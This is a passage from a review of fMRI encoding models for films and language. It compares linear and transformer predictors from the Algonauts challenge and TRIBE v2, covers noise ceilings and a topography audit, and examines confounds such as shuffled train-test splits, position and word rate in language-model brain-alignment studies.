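TRIBE passes its features through an eight-layer transformer that covers 100 TRs, or about two and a half minutes of film, at a time. MedARC's model uses only linear steps after the pretrained networks. It reduces the features from each of five networks to 192 numbers per TR, smooths and shifts them in time with a convolution (a learned weighted sum over neighbouring TRs), adds the five results and applies a linear output layer. The model has 3.5 million weights, trains in under two minutes on one modern GPU, and scored 0.203 on the unfamiliar films without averaging.

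This result seems to conflict with a test in *TRIBE*, where removing the transformer lowered accuracy from 0.31 to 0.23. But most of the transformer's advantage probably came from combining information over time, which a linear model can also do, rather than from nonlinear mapping. The transformer is the part of TRIBE that passes information between moments in the film, so removing it also removes the model's main way of handling the slow BOLD response. Torrico Villanueva and colleagues found a similar drop on *Friends* season 6, from 0.304 to 0.200, when they removed only the convolution from their linear model.

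*MultiFlow* (Bui, Vo and colleagues, 2026) compared the entries more directly by retraining one model of each type on the same features, taken from ten pretrained networks. MedARC's linear model scored 0.2054 on the unfamiliar films, VIBE 0.1968 and TRIBE 0.1705. The TRIBE score is probably too low, because this version averaged the features of all ten networks, whereas the original by default joins the features of three networks end to end. The results still give no evidence that a transformer is needed. Eren and colleagues also tried adding a transformer to their recurrent model, but dropped it because it brought no meaningful gain.

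A more flexible network can predict brain responses less accurately than a linear model. Bui and colleagues trained a large transformer to minimise squared error, and its score fell from 0.269 on *Friends* season 7 to 0.132 on the unfamiliar films. The linear model's score fell less, from 0.306 to 0.205. The transformer had probably learned patterns that hold in *Friends* but not in other films. Bui and colleagues then trained the same architecture to generate a range of possible brain responses instead of one best guess. On the unfamiliar films, a single generated response scored 0.198 and the average of five scored 0.208, both close to the linear model's 0.205.

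The near tie suggests that a linear mapping from the frozen networks' hidden states can recover almost everything the winning entries predicted from them. It doesn't show that the brain is linearly related to those states in general, because parcels average over millions of neurons, which may hide nonlinear detail, and all the entries trained on the same 65 hours of film. A gap of 0.005 between two entries is no reason to think one architecture works more like the brain than the other.

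### What 0.21 means

Accuracy varies widely between films, viewers and parts of the brain. *TRIBE* scored 0.26 on *Pulp Fiction*, 0.24 on *Princess Mononoke*, 0.23 on *Passe-partout*, 0.19 on both *World of Tomorrow* and *Planet Earth*, and 0.17 on the silent Chaplin film. Its average for individual viewers ranged from 0.17 to 0.24. Eren and colleagues averaged 0.63 over the four viewers in their best-predicted parcel. Schad and colleagues found some of their poorest predictions in the intraparietal sulcus, which is involved in directing attention, and in the temporal pole and limbic areas. They suggest that activity there may depend on a viewer's own memories or bodily state, which no description of the film could include, and that the scanner's signal is worse in some of these places.

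The winning model's correlation of 0.2146 means that it explained about 5 per cent of the variance in the recorded signal (0.2146² ≈ 0.046). Much of the rest is noise. TRIBE's accuracy on held-out recordings similar to its training data was about 0.31, or 0.54 after correction for noise, which implies an average noise ceiling of about 0.57. If the unfamiliar films have the same ceiling, the winning model reached roughly 37 per cent of the maximum possible correlation and explained roughly 14 per cent of the explainable variance.

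However, that ceiling applies to the average of two viewings. The ceiling for a single viewing, estimated from the same recordings, is about 0.44. The winner reached 48 per cent of the correlation possible under that ceiling, or 23 per cent of the explainable variance. The true share of explainable variance is therefore probably between a seventh and a quarter, although the ceiling for these films could be different.

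The models certainly miss some brain activity that is not noise. Torrico Villanueva and colleagues trained a second model that predicts one viewer's brain activity during *Life* from the recordings of the other three viewers. It outperformed their film-based model across the brain, by an especially large margin in the dorsal attention network, a set of regions that help direct gaze and attention. The viewers therefore shared responses to the film that the pretrained features did not capture. Eye movements may be one cause, since viewers tend to look at the same places and the features don't include where anyone looked.

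In most brain areas, the film-based model beat the plain correlation between two viewings of *Life*, but that correlation is lower than the true ceiling on prediction accuracy.

### New people and new films: TRIBE v2

In May 2026 d'Ascoli and colleagues released TRIBE v2, a larger successor to TRIBE that predicts responses across the cortical surface and in deeper brain structures. They report using over 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people, but this total includes the test data. They trained the model on 451.6 hours from 25 people, who watched films, silent clips or short videos, or listened to stories, and tested it on 666.1 hours from another 695 people.

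The team gave the model an extra output layer to predict responses for people outside the training data. During training, a random tenth of the examples went through this layer instead of the viewer's own, so it learned a response common to all the viewers. The results from the challenge suggest that viewers' responses have much in common. When Torrico Villanueva and colleagues used one output layer for all four viewers, accuracy on *Friends* season 6 fell only from 0.304 to 0.273.

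TRIBE v2 predicted the average response of a new group better than most individual recordings from that group did. In the Human Connectome Project films, its correlation with the group average was near 0.4, about twice that of the median participant. This is useful for planning experiments, but it is less remarkable than it sounds, because a single recording contains scanner noise and individual differences that a model's prediction lacks. If noise has three times the variance of the signal, even a perfectly typical person's recording correlates at only 0.50 with the noiseless group response, while a model that explains a third of the variance in that response reaches 0.58.

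The group average gives another estimate of how much remains to be explained. If a typical recording correlates at 0.2 with the average, noise and individual differences have about 24 times the variance of the shared response. Averaging 176 people removes most of that extra variance and leaves a correlation ceiling of roughly 0.94. A correlation of 0.4 then accounts for about 18 per cent of the explainable variance, which is within the range estimated for the challenge.

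d'Ascoli and colleagues also compared TRIBE v2 with a linear model trained on the same features, and TRIBE v2 was significantly better on all the datasets. The linear model's convolution spanned only nine TRs, however, while the transformer covered 100 seconds. In MedARC's tests, widening a linear model's convolution from nine TRs to 45 raised accuracy on *Friends* season 6 from 0.282 to 0.304. A better linear baseline would probably have narrowed the gap, although it's hard to say by how much.

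The largest improvement came from fine-tuning, which here means briefly training the whole model further on at most an hour of data from each new person. The fine-tuned model was two to four times as accurate as a linear model trained from scratch on the same data. This mainly shows the value of earlier training on other people's brain responses, which the linear model lacked.

### Simulated experiments

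A model that predicts brain responses to any video or sound can also be used to simulate experiments. d'Ascoli and colleagues tested this with experiments from the Individual Brain Charting dataset, which contains recordings of the same volunteers doing a collection of standard tasks. They showed the model pictures for one second every eight seconds and analysed its predictions as if they were real recordings. Faces, places, bodies and written characters each produced stronger predicted responses in the region known to respond most to them. The predicted signal peaked five seconds after each picture, as a real BOLD response would. In simulated language experiments, sentences produced a stronger response than word lists, mainly in the left hemisphere, as they do in people.

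These are good results for a model trained mostly on films, clips and stories. But the tests measured the similarity between predicted and real maps, and most of the effects are among the best known in neuroscience, so the results don't show whether the model would predict a new experiment correctly. *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (2026) describes an independent attempt to use the model to repeat an experiment on how people view charts. Agreement was strongest in visual and occipital regions. The researchers had no natural way to give the model the original volunteers' task instructions. They advise using its predictions as a supplement and comparing them with real fMRI only qualitatively.

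### Does more data keep helping?

d'Ascoli and colleagues report that accuracy on the CNeuroMod data rose log-linearly with the hours of training data per person, without any plateau. Scotti and Tripathy, commenting on a similar curve for the original TRIBE, thought that the gains were sub-linear and levelling off.

The two descriptions are largely compatible, because log-linear growth means that every doubling of the data adds the same amount of accuracy. If each doubling added 0.02, going from 10 to 20 hours per person would add 0.02, and so would going from 40 to 80. The next 0.02 would take another 80 hours. The curve is straight if hours are plotted on a logarithmic scale, but it flattens on an ordinary scale. Scotti and Tripathy are right that equal gains take more and more data, and d'Ascoli and colleagues are right that nobody has yet found the point where more data stops helping.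 Such a point must exist, because accuracy can't rise above the noise ceiling.

Most of the CNeuroMod hours are *Friends*, so the curve is also weak evidence about unfamiliar films. Training on another hundred hours of *Friends* might do little to improve predictions for a silent comedy.

Better features may improve predictions with fewer resources. On the public leaderboard that stayed open after the challenge, the top score on the unfamiliar films was 0.2551 on 10 November 2026. The entry, from *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, combines features from models that process video, sound and text together. Its score is not directly comparable with TRIBE's 0.2146, because the open leaderboard allows unlimited submissions and teams can adjust their models based on the scores they receive. Torrico Villanueva and colleagues noticed this problem during the contest. They could have raised their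 score from 0.2085 to 0.2105 without improving any model, by choosing their best past submission for each film.

### An audit of TRIBE v2

A model can also have a high average correlation and still lack basic features of the brain. Strawa (2026), in *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, tested whether TRIBE v2 reproduces three of the best-established facts about the sensory cortex. The first is retinotopy, the map-like layout of the early visual cortex, in which neighbouring points in the visual field activate neighbouring patches of cortex and the left half of the field activates the right hemisphere. The second is tonotopy, the corresponding layout for pitch in the auditory cortex. The third is the strong response to motion in a small area called MT+.

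Strawa showed the model the patterns that researchers use to map these areas in volunteers: rotating wedges, expanding rings, flickering half-screens, moving and still dots, and tones that sweep up and down in pitch. It then analyzed the predictions with standard fMRI methods. To check that this analysis could detect maps, Strawa first ran it on an artificial model with known maps built in and on another without them. The analysis found the maps in the first and no reliable maps in the second.

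| Test | Artificial model with maps | TRIBE v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for the opposite half of the visual field (effect size) | 2.73 | 0.05 |
| Match with the known map of visual angle (correlation) | 0.997 | −0.02 |
| Spread of preferred pitch in the auditory cortex (octaves) | 2.0 | 0.14 |
| Preference for moving over still dots in MT+ (effect size) | 3.95 | 4.31 |

TRIBE v2 had no retinotopic map of visual angle and no tonotopic map, but its response to motion was strong in the expected area, MT+. Of the 1 per cent of cortical points with the strongest preference for motion, 22 per cent lay in MT+, which covers only 0.42 per cent of the cortex. This share fell to 10.7 per cent when Strawa removed the silent audio track from the videos, but the effect remained clear. Strawa could not determine whether the model represents distance from the centre of gaze. An apparent map of this distance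 was absent with the standard rings but appeared when the rings changed in size or shape, so it may reflect general image properties rather than position.

The visual map is probably missing because TRIBE v2 averages the video features over the whole picture before it predicts anything, which discards most information about where things are. d'Ascoli and colleagues adopted this step to keep the data manageable and expected it to reduce accuracy in early visual areas. More training data would probably not restore the map. The missing pitch map is harder to explain, because the model does not average its audio features over pitch in the same way. Strawa suggests that the cause may be the training data (mostly speech and film sound), the audio network, or the way the model combines its features.

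One person carried out the audit, which compares the model's average viewer with standard atlases. The primary auditory cortex has only about 45 points at the model's resolution, so a fine pitch map would be hard to detect. But the lack of any left–right difference in the visual cortex is hard to attribute to resolution. TRIBE v2 may work for simulated experiments that depend on what is in a picture, such as faces against places, but it will not work for those that depend on where something appears.

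## What does the language model contribute when the stimulus is a film?

Most of the accuracy figures for whole films come from models that combine text, sound and pictures, so we can't tell from them how much the text contributed. Films are also hard to represent with a language model because much of what happens in them happens without words. Suppose a character says "I read the letter and burned it", and the camera then stays on the ashes in the fireplace for ten seconds while nobody speaks. Researchers have three ways to turn this scene into hidden states.

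Researchers can use the transcript, which has one seven-word line and then nothing. In the half-second bins that d'Ascoli and colleagues use, the shot of the ashes becomes 20 rows of zeros. Researchers can also have a person or another AI model write a description, such as "a pile of ashes glows in a fireplace", and run that sentence through the language model. Or they can give the frames to a multimodal model, which joins a language model to networks for images or sound.

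The transcript contains only words that the viewer also heard, while the description contains what its writer noticed on the screen. The language model just re-encodes that information. So if the description predicts a brain region well, that is partly because of what the writer saw.

### Text, sound and pictures separately

d'Ascoli and colleagues retrained TRIBE v2 on the CNeuroMod recordings with some of its inputs removed. With a single input, video gave the highest average accuracy across the cortex, audio came next and text came last. *Probing Multimodal Fusion in the Brain* (2025) also reports that sound and pictures dominate. But the ranking differed between regions. Video was best in the occipital and parietal cortex, audio was best near the auditory cortex, and text was best in the language areas and in large parts of the prefrontal cortex.

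Text's average is low partly because it is taken over the whole cortex, including large visual areas whose responses are hard to predict from a transcript, especially when nobody is speaking. The ranking also depends on the three networks that supplied the features. The text features came from a Llama model with 3 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and a larger one might have done better. However, text's lead in parts of the prefrontal cortex may be small, because the map shows only which input scored highest at each point, not by how much.

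Combining all three inputs helped most around the junction of the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes, where accuracy was up to 50 per cent higher than with the best single input. The gain was smaller in the prefrontal cortex. d'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that their model captures interactions between the modalities. It may, but adding up separate contributions from each input could also produce a gain of this size. If two inputs predict entirely separate parts of the signal and each reaches a correlation of 0.20 alone, each explains 4 per cent of the variance. Together they explain 8 per cent, which is a correlation of 0.28 and a gain of 41 per cent. With three such inputs the gain would be 73 per cent.

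Even in the language areas, the transcript may not be the best predictor of responses. In *Ubiquitous cortical sensitivity to visual information during naturalistic, audiovisual movie viewing*, Small, Lee Masson and colleagues (2025) used separate tasks to locate the regions in each viewer that respond to language and to social interaction, then modelled those regions' responses to part of an episode of *Sherlock*. According to a review of the study in *Open reviews* (2025), a vision network explained the largest share of the variance.

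*High-level visual information underlies social and language processing in the STS*, an abstract, uses a 45-minute film to compare AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, with sBERT. sBERT turns sentences into vectors and processed the film's spoken content. In the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove in the side of the brain, both networks described the language regions equally well, even though their features were uncorrelated in the film. The last two layers of AlexNet, which respond more to objects than to edges, gave the best fit.

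Dong and Toneva (2023), in *Vision-Language Integration in Multimodal Video Transformers (Partially) Aligns with the Brain*, found instead that visual states alone predicted the language regions poorly, whereas joint vision-language states predicted them better than language states did. The joint states did best in the angular gyrus, a parietal region that responds to meaning in both words and pictures. The two results may disagree because they come from different networks, but both suggest that a language region's response to a film depends on more than the dialogue.

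Another approach is to fit a regression to responses to stories and use it to predict responses to films, or the reverse. Tang, Du and colleagues (2023) did this in *Brain encoding models based on multimodal transformers can transfer across language and vision*, using a multimodal transformer that makes it possible by representing words and pictures with the same features. Their success is evidence that part of what the regression learns is common to events people hear about and events they see.

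### Several levels of description

In *Unveiling Multi-level and Multi-modal Semantic Representations in the Human Brain*, Nakagi, Matsuyama and colleagues (2024) had six Japanese speakers watch 8.3 hours of films and series, with the foreign ones dubbed into Japanese. Annotators described the material at five levels. The researchers translated the descriptions into English with DeepL, ran them through language models, and used variance partitioning to find what each level explained in the fMRI responses that the other four did not.

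| Description | When it changes | Where it explained variance of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Speech (transcript) | With each line | Auditory cortex |
| Objects in the scene | Every second | Visual cortex |
| Background story | Every 5 seconds | Higher visual cortex, precuneus, frontal cortex |
| Summary of the plot | Every 1 to 3 minutes | Nowhere |
| Time and place | When the screen changes | Nowhere |

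The training data lasted 22,262 seconds, so it contained only about 120 to 370 different summaries, each represented by 1,280 numbers. A regression has little chance of finding stable weights from so few distinct examples. The result therefore doesn't show that the brain fails to track the plot over several minutes. Nakagi and colleagues also suspect that the modelling or the limits of fMRI explain it.

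Nakagi and colleagues also ran a fairly clean test of what the language model adds, passing the same descriptions through four transformers and Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Llama 2 predicted brain responses better than Word2Vec for speech, objects and story in all six viewers, and the larger models had a particular advantage on the story descriptions. Because the annotators' descriptions were the same in every run, the improvement must come from how the language model represents the text. But the test recordings came from the last part of each film or episode, and the training data included the earlier parts, so we can't conclude much about unfamiliar films.

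### Machine annotation

Multimodal models can now do much of the slow work of annotating films. In *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development*, 66 viewers aged 5 to 22 watched ten minutes of *Despicable Me* and the 3.3-minute animation *The Present*. A multimodal model, LLaDA-V, described one frame for every TR, and a sentence encoder turned each description into a vector. A banded ridge regression combined these vectors with two other feature sets. One was the first layer of AlexNet, which responds to edges and contrast. The other consisted of six social measures: human and machine ratings of how strongly a scene evokes the characters' thoughts and feelings, human and machine ratings of how pleasant it is, the number of people on screen, and whether a face is visible.

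The visual features predicted responses across much of the cortex. The descriptions predicted responses in fewer places, mainly the dorsal attention network and visual areas, with some effect in the right temporal lobe. The results for the social features did not survive correction for multiple comparisons in any of the 114 regions.

This failure is surprising because the ratings were reasonable. For *Despicable Me*, one model's pleasantness ratings correlated at 0.74 with the average human rating. When the researchers correlated single ratings with brain responses, human ratings of how strongly a scene evokes the characters' mental states were consistently related to activity in 12 regions across three films. The joint regression is a harder test because the other feature sets could already supply much of the social information. In the two films it covered, the number of people and the presence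 of faces correlated highly with both the AlexNet features and the descriptions. Thirteen minutes of film per viewer is also very little data for separating overlapping features.

The effects of the descriptions were small too. In the dorsal attention network, the descriptions explained 1.7 per cent of the variance in the oldest third of viewers and 0.4 per cent in the youngest. The researchers didn't correct this comparison for multiple tests, and the difference was not significant under one of the four ways they divided the recordings for cross-validation.

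Li (2026), in *Mapping the movie-watching brain with AI-derived semantics*, used numerical scores instead of sentences. Li took 293 overlapping clips of about 20 seconds each, with sound, from the Human Connectome Project films and gave them to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini scored each clip from 0 to 1 on 11 scales, including dialogue, presence of people, motion, brightness and threat. Li used these scores to predict the responses of 360 brain regions, averaged over 176 viewers. In the best-predicted regions, mostly in the upper and front parts of the temporal lobe, the scores explained over 30 per cent of the variance across clips. That is far above the Algonauts results, but the figures are not comparable because averaging over 20 seconds and 176 people removes most of the noise.

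Dialogue had the largest weights overall, with the highest in auditory association areas. A scale that is 1 when somebody talks throughout the clip and 0 when nobody does will predict activity in any region that responds to voices, even though it contains nothing about what people say. Li argues that no one or two features drive the results, because accuracy rose substantially when later principal components of the ratings entered the regression. This argument is weak because principal components are ordered by how much the ratings vary along them, and a scale that strongly predicts brain responses can fall in a late one.

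Li also points out that outside researchers cannot access Gemini's hidden states. The study therefore tests whether Gemini's answers about a film track brain activity. Two models with very different internal workings could give the same 11 scores and so produce the same brain predictions.

### Are descriptions just pictures in words?

The obvious objection to all of this work is that a scene description includes visual content. Nakagi and colleagues' result for objects is the clearest example. Llama 2's hidden states predicted activity in the visual cortex, but the visual cortex was presumably responding to the objects on the screen, which the annotators had listed. The result can be explained without assuming that the visual cortex processes sentences.

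The study of 66 viewers measured how strongly the descriptions correlated with the first layer of AlexNet, which responds to edges and contrast. The correlation was high for *Despicable Me*, which supplied three quarters of the brain images, and near zero for *Partly Cloudy*, a third animation. Descriptions can therefore contain information that edges and contrast lack, but the regression did not include *Partly Cloudy*, because its viewers and TR were different.

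The visual control was also weak. The researchers first averaged each AlexNet channel over the whole frame, and these features explained little even in visual regions. Keeping the spatial layout improved them substantially, and without that change the descriptions would probably have looked more important. But the features still came from the first layer of AlexNet, which contains nothing about objects, faces or bodies. In the film study with sBERT, the last two layers of AlexNet fitted the superior temporal sulcus best, so a stronger visual control could well account for part of what the descriptions explain there.

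In *Computational Counterfactuals Reveal Non-Additive Audiovisual Semantics in Natural Movie Responses*, Li (2026) tested how Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings depend on its input. The model rated 270 of the clips three times: intact, with the sound removed, and with a black screen in place of the picture. The viewers had all watched the films with sound.

| Input to Gemini | Number of scales | Average variance explained across the cortex |
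|---|---|---|
| Picture and sound | 12 | 9.6% |
| Picture only | 8 | 6.9% |
| Sound only | 9 | 2.7% |
| Picture-only and sound-only scores combined into the same 12 scales | 12 | 7.5% |

Without dialogue, Gemini's scores explained about 70 per cent as much variance as they did with the full clip, so most of the fit comes from things a viewer could see with the sound off. Scoring the intact clip still did better than combining separate scores. This advantage appeared in 94 per cent of the viewers, but it averaged only 0.7 per cent of the variance per viewer.

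The labels on such scales may be unreliable. Of the 12 scales, "acoustic loudness" gained the most from scoring picture and sound together. A clip's loudness does not depend on what it looks like, so the loudness score for an intact clip probably also reflects something visible, such as fast action. Alternatively, Gemini may judge sound less well when the screen is black. Either way, a good fit from a scale called "loudness", "threat" or "social interaction" is weak evidence that a region responds to what the label names.

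The ratings also transferred poorly to a film absent from the training data. The predictions correlated with the measured response at 0.27, but the average $R^2$ was −0.24, which is worse than always predicting the mean. The predictions partly followed the rises and falls of the response but got its size wrong.

A better answer to the objection is to put text features in the same regression as features from a strong vision network. Nakagi and colleagues did this for dialogue, using features from a language model given the transcript, an image network, an audio network, and LLaVA, a multimodal model given both frames and transcript. LLaVA explained variance in the association cortex that the other three did not, which is good evidence that combining words and pictures inside one network adds something. This doesn't settle the question for scene descriptions, because the story descriptions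 were compared only with other texts, not with the image network.

### Giving the model a video and an instruction

Oota, Pahwa and colleagues (2025), in *Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs*, recorded the hidden states of multimodal models while the models wrote answers to questions about a film. The models were instruction-tuned, meaning further trained on many tasks phrased as requests. The brain data came from four CNeuroMod participants who watched the four films in its Movie10 collection. The test data were responses to the nature documentary *Life*, averaged over two viewings.

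Oota and colleagues used 13 video instructions. Some were requests for plain content, such as "Can you describe the video content in detail?" Others were questions about where the scene takes place, what emotions the characters express, why a character acted in a certain way, or what the central conflict is and how it is resolved. The models' answers are in effect machine annotations, but the researchers used the hidden states behind the words, so they could study the inside of the network, which Li could not do with Gemini.

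The six instruction-tuned video models predicted brain responses about 9 per cent better than two multimodal models without instruction tuning, 15 per cent better than older multimodal models and 20 per cent better than video-only or audio-only models. The models also differ in size, design and training data, so Oota and colleagues rightly do not attribute these gaps to instruction tuning. They make a more useful comparison within two model families, InternVL and Qwen-2.5-VL, by testing versions from before and after instruction tuning with the same prompt. In both families, the tuned version did better at every layer. Giving Qwen-2.5-VL an instruction also raised its brain score from 0.639 to 0.746.

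These scores are on a different scale from the Algonauts results, so they look very high in comparison. The ceiling comes from predicting each viewer from the other three, and the averages include any voxel whose ceiling is at least 0.05, a threshold low enough to inflate them greatly.

For each voxel, Oota and colleagues also recorded which instruction gave the best prediction. The request for a detailed description won most often across the brain. Other instructions did well in particular regions:

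- In the angular gyrus, the question about the storyline won in 20.3 per cent of voxels.
- In the posterior cingulate cortex, which is active when people remember events, it won in 28.3 per cent.
- In the middle frontal gyrus, the question about emotions won in 26.4 per cent.

With 13 instructions, each would win in 7.7 per cent of voxels if the choice were random, so these shares are well above chance on a simple count. But neighbouring voxels have similar signals, so a chance win in one voxel can extend across a patch of cortex, and only four people took part. The result is also harder to interpret because the test film, *Life*, is about animals and has no single storyline. A model asked to explain how its central conflict is resolved will probably just describe what is on the screen. It therefore seems premature to say that the posterior cingulate cortex matched the model's representation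 of the narrative.

To separate the inputs, Oota and colleagues gave one model, Qwen-2.5-Omni, the video with sound, the video alone and the sound alone. These are its brain scores:

| Input | Whole brain | Language regions | Visual regions | Auditory regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video and sound | 0.670 | 0.685 | 0.689 | 0.681 |
| Video only | 0.601 | 0.615 | 0.629 | 0.629 |
| Sound only | 0.534 | 0.545 | 0.521 | 0.560 |

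Silent video reached 90 per cent of the full score. It beat the soundtrack in language regions, even though the soundtrack contains all of the narration. It also beat the soundtrack in auditory regions, although the identical scores for silent video in visual and auditory regions could be a copying error. The oddest result is that a model given only the soundtrack scored 0.521 in visual regions, about three quarters of the score with both inputs. Sounds and pictures go together in a film, so a soundtrack can predict some visual responses. But sound alone should not predict regions as different as the visual and auditory cortex almost equally well. The small gap suggests that a good part of every score in the table comes from something all the inputs share, such as the slow rise and fall of activity from scene to scene.

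## How much of the match can come from confounds and flexible fitting?

The inputs in Oota and colleagues' test probably shared a confound, something that varies along with the features and predicts brain responses in their place. The best-studied case involves one of the field's most influential results. In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings and reported that the best transformers predict nearly 100 per cent of the explainable variance in responses to sentences. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted the brain recordings better. Schrimpf and colleagues took these results as strong evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language.

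### The three datasets behind the claim

The dataset names give the first author and year of the original experiment. In Pereira2018, ten people read short passages in an fMRI scanner, one sentence at a time. In Fedorenko2016, five people read 52 eight-word sentences while electrodes recorded directly from their brains. In Blank2014, five people listened to eight stories of about five minutes each in an fMRI scanner. Only the stories are naturalistic, and none of the datasets includes a film.

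GPT2-XL, the best model overall, reached close to 100 per cent of the noise ceiling on the passages and the single sentences, but 32 per cent on the stories. The ceilings were low, with correlations of 0.32 for the passages, 0.17 for the sentences and 0.20 for the stories. A model with a perfect score on the passages would therefore explain only about 10 per cent of the variance in the recordings. On the stories, GPT2-XL's correlation was only about 0.06.

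Because these ceilings are so low, a weak confound can get a high score. A confound that correlates with the signal at 0.10 would score 31 per cent on the passages and 59 per cent on the single sentences.

### Shuffled test data

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, traced much of the 2021 result to the shuffled split Schrimpf and colleagues had used, which assigned sentences to the training and test data without regard to their order. The regression could therefore train on the first and third sentences of a passage and then predict the second.

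Randomly splitting TRs into training and test sets can inflate the match because the BOLD signal changes slowly. Suppose each BOLD value correlates at 0.8 with the one before it, and depends on earlier values only through that one. Predicting each test value by copying the value before it then gives $r = 0.8$, without using any information about the film. Averaging the values on either side gives 0.88. If a random 80 per cent of the TRs go into the training data, 96 per cent of the test TRs have at least one neighbour there.

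In this example, the correlation between TRs falls from 0.64 at a distance of two TRs to 0.11 at ten and $0.8^{30} \approx 0.001$ at thirty (about 45 seconds in CNeuroMod). Careful researchers therefore hold out long unbroken blocks (contiguous splits), so that only the TRs at the edges of a block have close neighbours in the training data. Real BOLD signals also drift slowly, so their correlation probably falls off more gradually than in this example. Holding out a whole scanning run or film is safer.

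An encoding model never receives the neighbouring BOLD values, so it can copy them only if its features are similar at neighbouring moments. A language model's hidden states tend to be, because each one reflects the preceding sentences. Hadidi and colleagues built features whose only property is this similarity between neighbours. Each sentence has its own column, which is largest at that sentence, smaller at its neighbours in the same passage and zero in all other passages. If the first and third sentences of a passage are in the training data, the regression weights store the brain's responses to them, and the prediction for the second sentence is a blend of the two.

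These features contain no words, but with shuffled splits they predicted brain responses about as well as GPT2-XL or better on all three datasets. They also accounted for over 80 per cent of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the passages, over half in the single sentences and nearly all in the stories. In an earlier paper by the same group, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, they explained about 104 times as much variance in the stories as GPT2-XL did. Some of the variance these features explain may still reflect a response to language, because sentences from one passage share a topic as well as being presented close together in time, and the three datasets can't separate the effects of topic and timing.

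With contiguous splits, the time-only features must score zero because the columns for a new passage were empty during training. GPT2-XL's accuracy fell but stayed above zero.

The change also overturned several conclusions. In the passages, the layers that had predicted best now tended to predict worst, and the layer-by-layer scores before and after the change correlated at between −0.60 and −0.86. Models that draw only on earlier words no longer consistently beat models that draw on words in both directions. The correlation with next-word prediction was no longer significant when static word vectors such as Word2Vec's, which predicted worst on all three datasets, were excluded.

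Most of the field did not make this mistake. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 language studies that used other datasets and found only one with shuffled splits. The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase reviewed their preprint in *Open reviews* and also checked a sample of well-known papers. All of them used contiguous splits or separate test stories, though the sample leaned towards familiar work, including some of Nastase's own.

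But contiguous splits don't fully remove the problem. Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (2025) used *LITcoder*, their software library for encoding models, to compare three kinds of split on two fMRI datasets of people listening to stories. Shuffled splits gave much higher scores than contiguous ones, and discarding a margin at the edges of each block lowered the scores further.

The Algonauts challenge avoids this problem because it tests on unseen episodes and films. A subtler leak is possible when the training and test data come from the same film. With a context window of 1,000 words, the hidden states in the first several minutes of a test block still reflect dialogue from the training block before it. Nastase mentions a stricter test in which researchers reset the context window at the boundary between the blocks.

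### Position, word rate and word meaning

Contiguous splits do not protect against a confound that works the same way in the training and test data. For example, Antonello and colleagues found that the fMRI signal in roughly the first 100 seconds of a story follows the listener's position in the story, and they removed this stretch from their test data. GPT-2 adds position information to every token, so it can predict such a trend, whereas static word vectors cannot. The transformer would then predict the signal better for a reason that has little to do with understanding the story. Film recordings may have the same problem, since each scanning run also has a beginning.

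The earlier paper by Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, tested how much of GPT2-XL's success on the Pereira2018 passages simpler features could reproduce. They used contiguous splits and banded ridge regression, and added one kind of feature at a time:

- the length of each sentence and its position in the passage
- static word vectors
- vectors that distinguish senses of a word, such as the animal and the computer device called a mouse
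- vectors for sentence structure, which they made by averaging GPT2-XL's states over 100 sentences with the same grammar but different content words

The table gives the share of GPT2-XL's explained variance that the features account for in the dataset's two experiments.

| Features so far | 384 sentences, nine readers | 243 sentences, six readers |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
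| With static word vectors | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| With word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| With sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

With all of these in the regression, adding GPT2-XL raised the explained variance from 0.0354 to 0.0388 in the first experiment and from 0.0576 to 0.0579 in the second.

Hadidi and colleagues then made a similar comparison on all three datasets, again with contiguous splits. Word rate here means the number of words that go with each brain measurement.

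| Dataset | Simple features | Share of GPT2-XL's explained variance they account for | Where GPT2-XL adds a significant amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | Position, word rate, static word vectors | Over 85% | 3.4% of voxels |
| Fedorenko2016 | Position, word rate | Over 80% | 4.7% of electrodes |
| Blank2014 | Position, word rate | Nearly 100% | None of 60 regions |

The main findings were the same for three other language models, including one from the Llama family. However, the figure for the stories in Blank2014 means little because GPT2-XL predicted the fMRI responses to them at chance level, so it explained almost no variance that the simple features could share.

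Some of these simple features may reflect real language processing. In Fedorenko2016, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning of the sentence, so a feature that counts words may be tracking that process. Static word vectors contain information about meaning, so whether they count as a confound depends on the claim. Their success supports the claim that these brain regions respond to what words mean, but it weakens the claim that a transformer combines words the way the brain does, since static vectors involve no attention heads.

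The position confound could also be a simpler explanation for a result in Parra (2025), *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*. Parra set the position information in 19 language models to zero, and the models' correlation with brain responses to some of the Pereira2018 sentences fell by up to 0.4. Parra takes this to mean that word order is important for brain alignment. But removing the position information also removes the confound, so we would expect a drop even if word order had no effect on the match.

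For spoken material, the simple features should also describe the sound. Nastase notes that many fMRI studies since 2016 have included word rate and the rate of speech sounds. In a study of attention heads, Kumar, Sumers and colleagues also marked silence and gave all these features a separate penalty. A film would need more controls, such as loudness, brightness, motion and the presence of faces.

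Head movement can distort comparisons between people. Binhuraib and colleagues found that listeners who moved more had lower scores in all three of their story datasets. If children move more than adults in the scanner, a difference in scores between younger and older film viewers may partly reflect movement.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Schrimpf and colleagues also tested models with random weights, training only the regression from the network to the brain. The untrained GPT2-XL reached about 51 per cent of the ceiling on average over the three datasets, and they suggested that the transformer's architecture might itself be brain-like. They also tried random word vectors of the same size, which scored below 15 per cent, so the number of features could not be the whole explanation. But those vectors contained no information about position in a passage, so this check could not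 detect a position confound.

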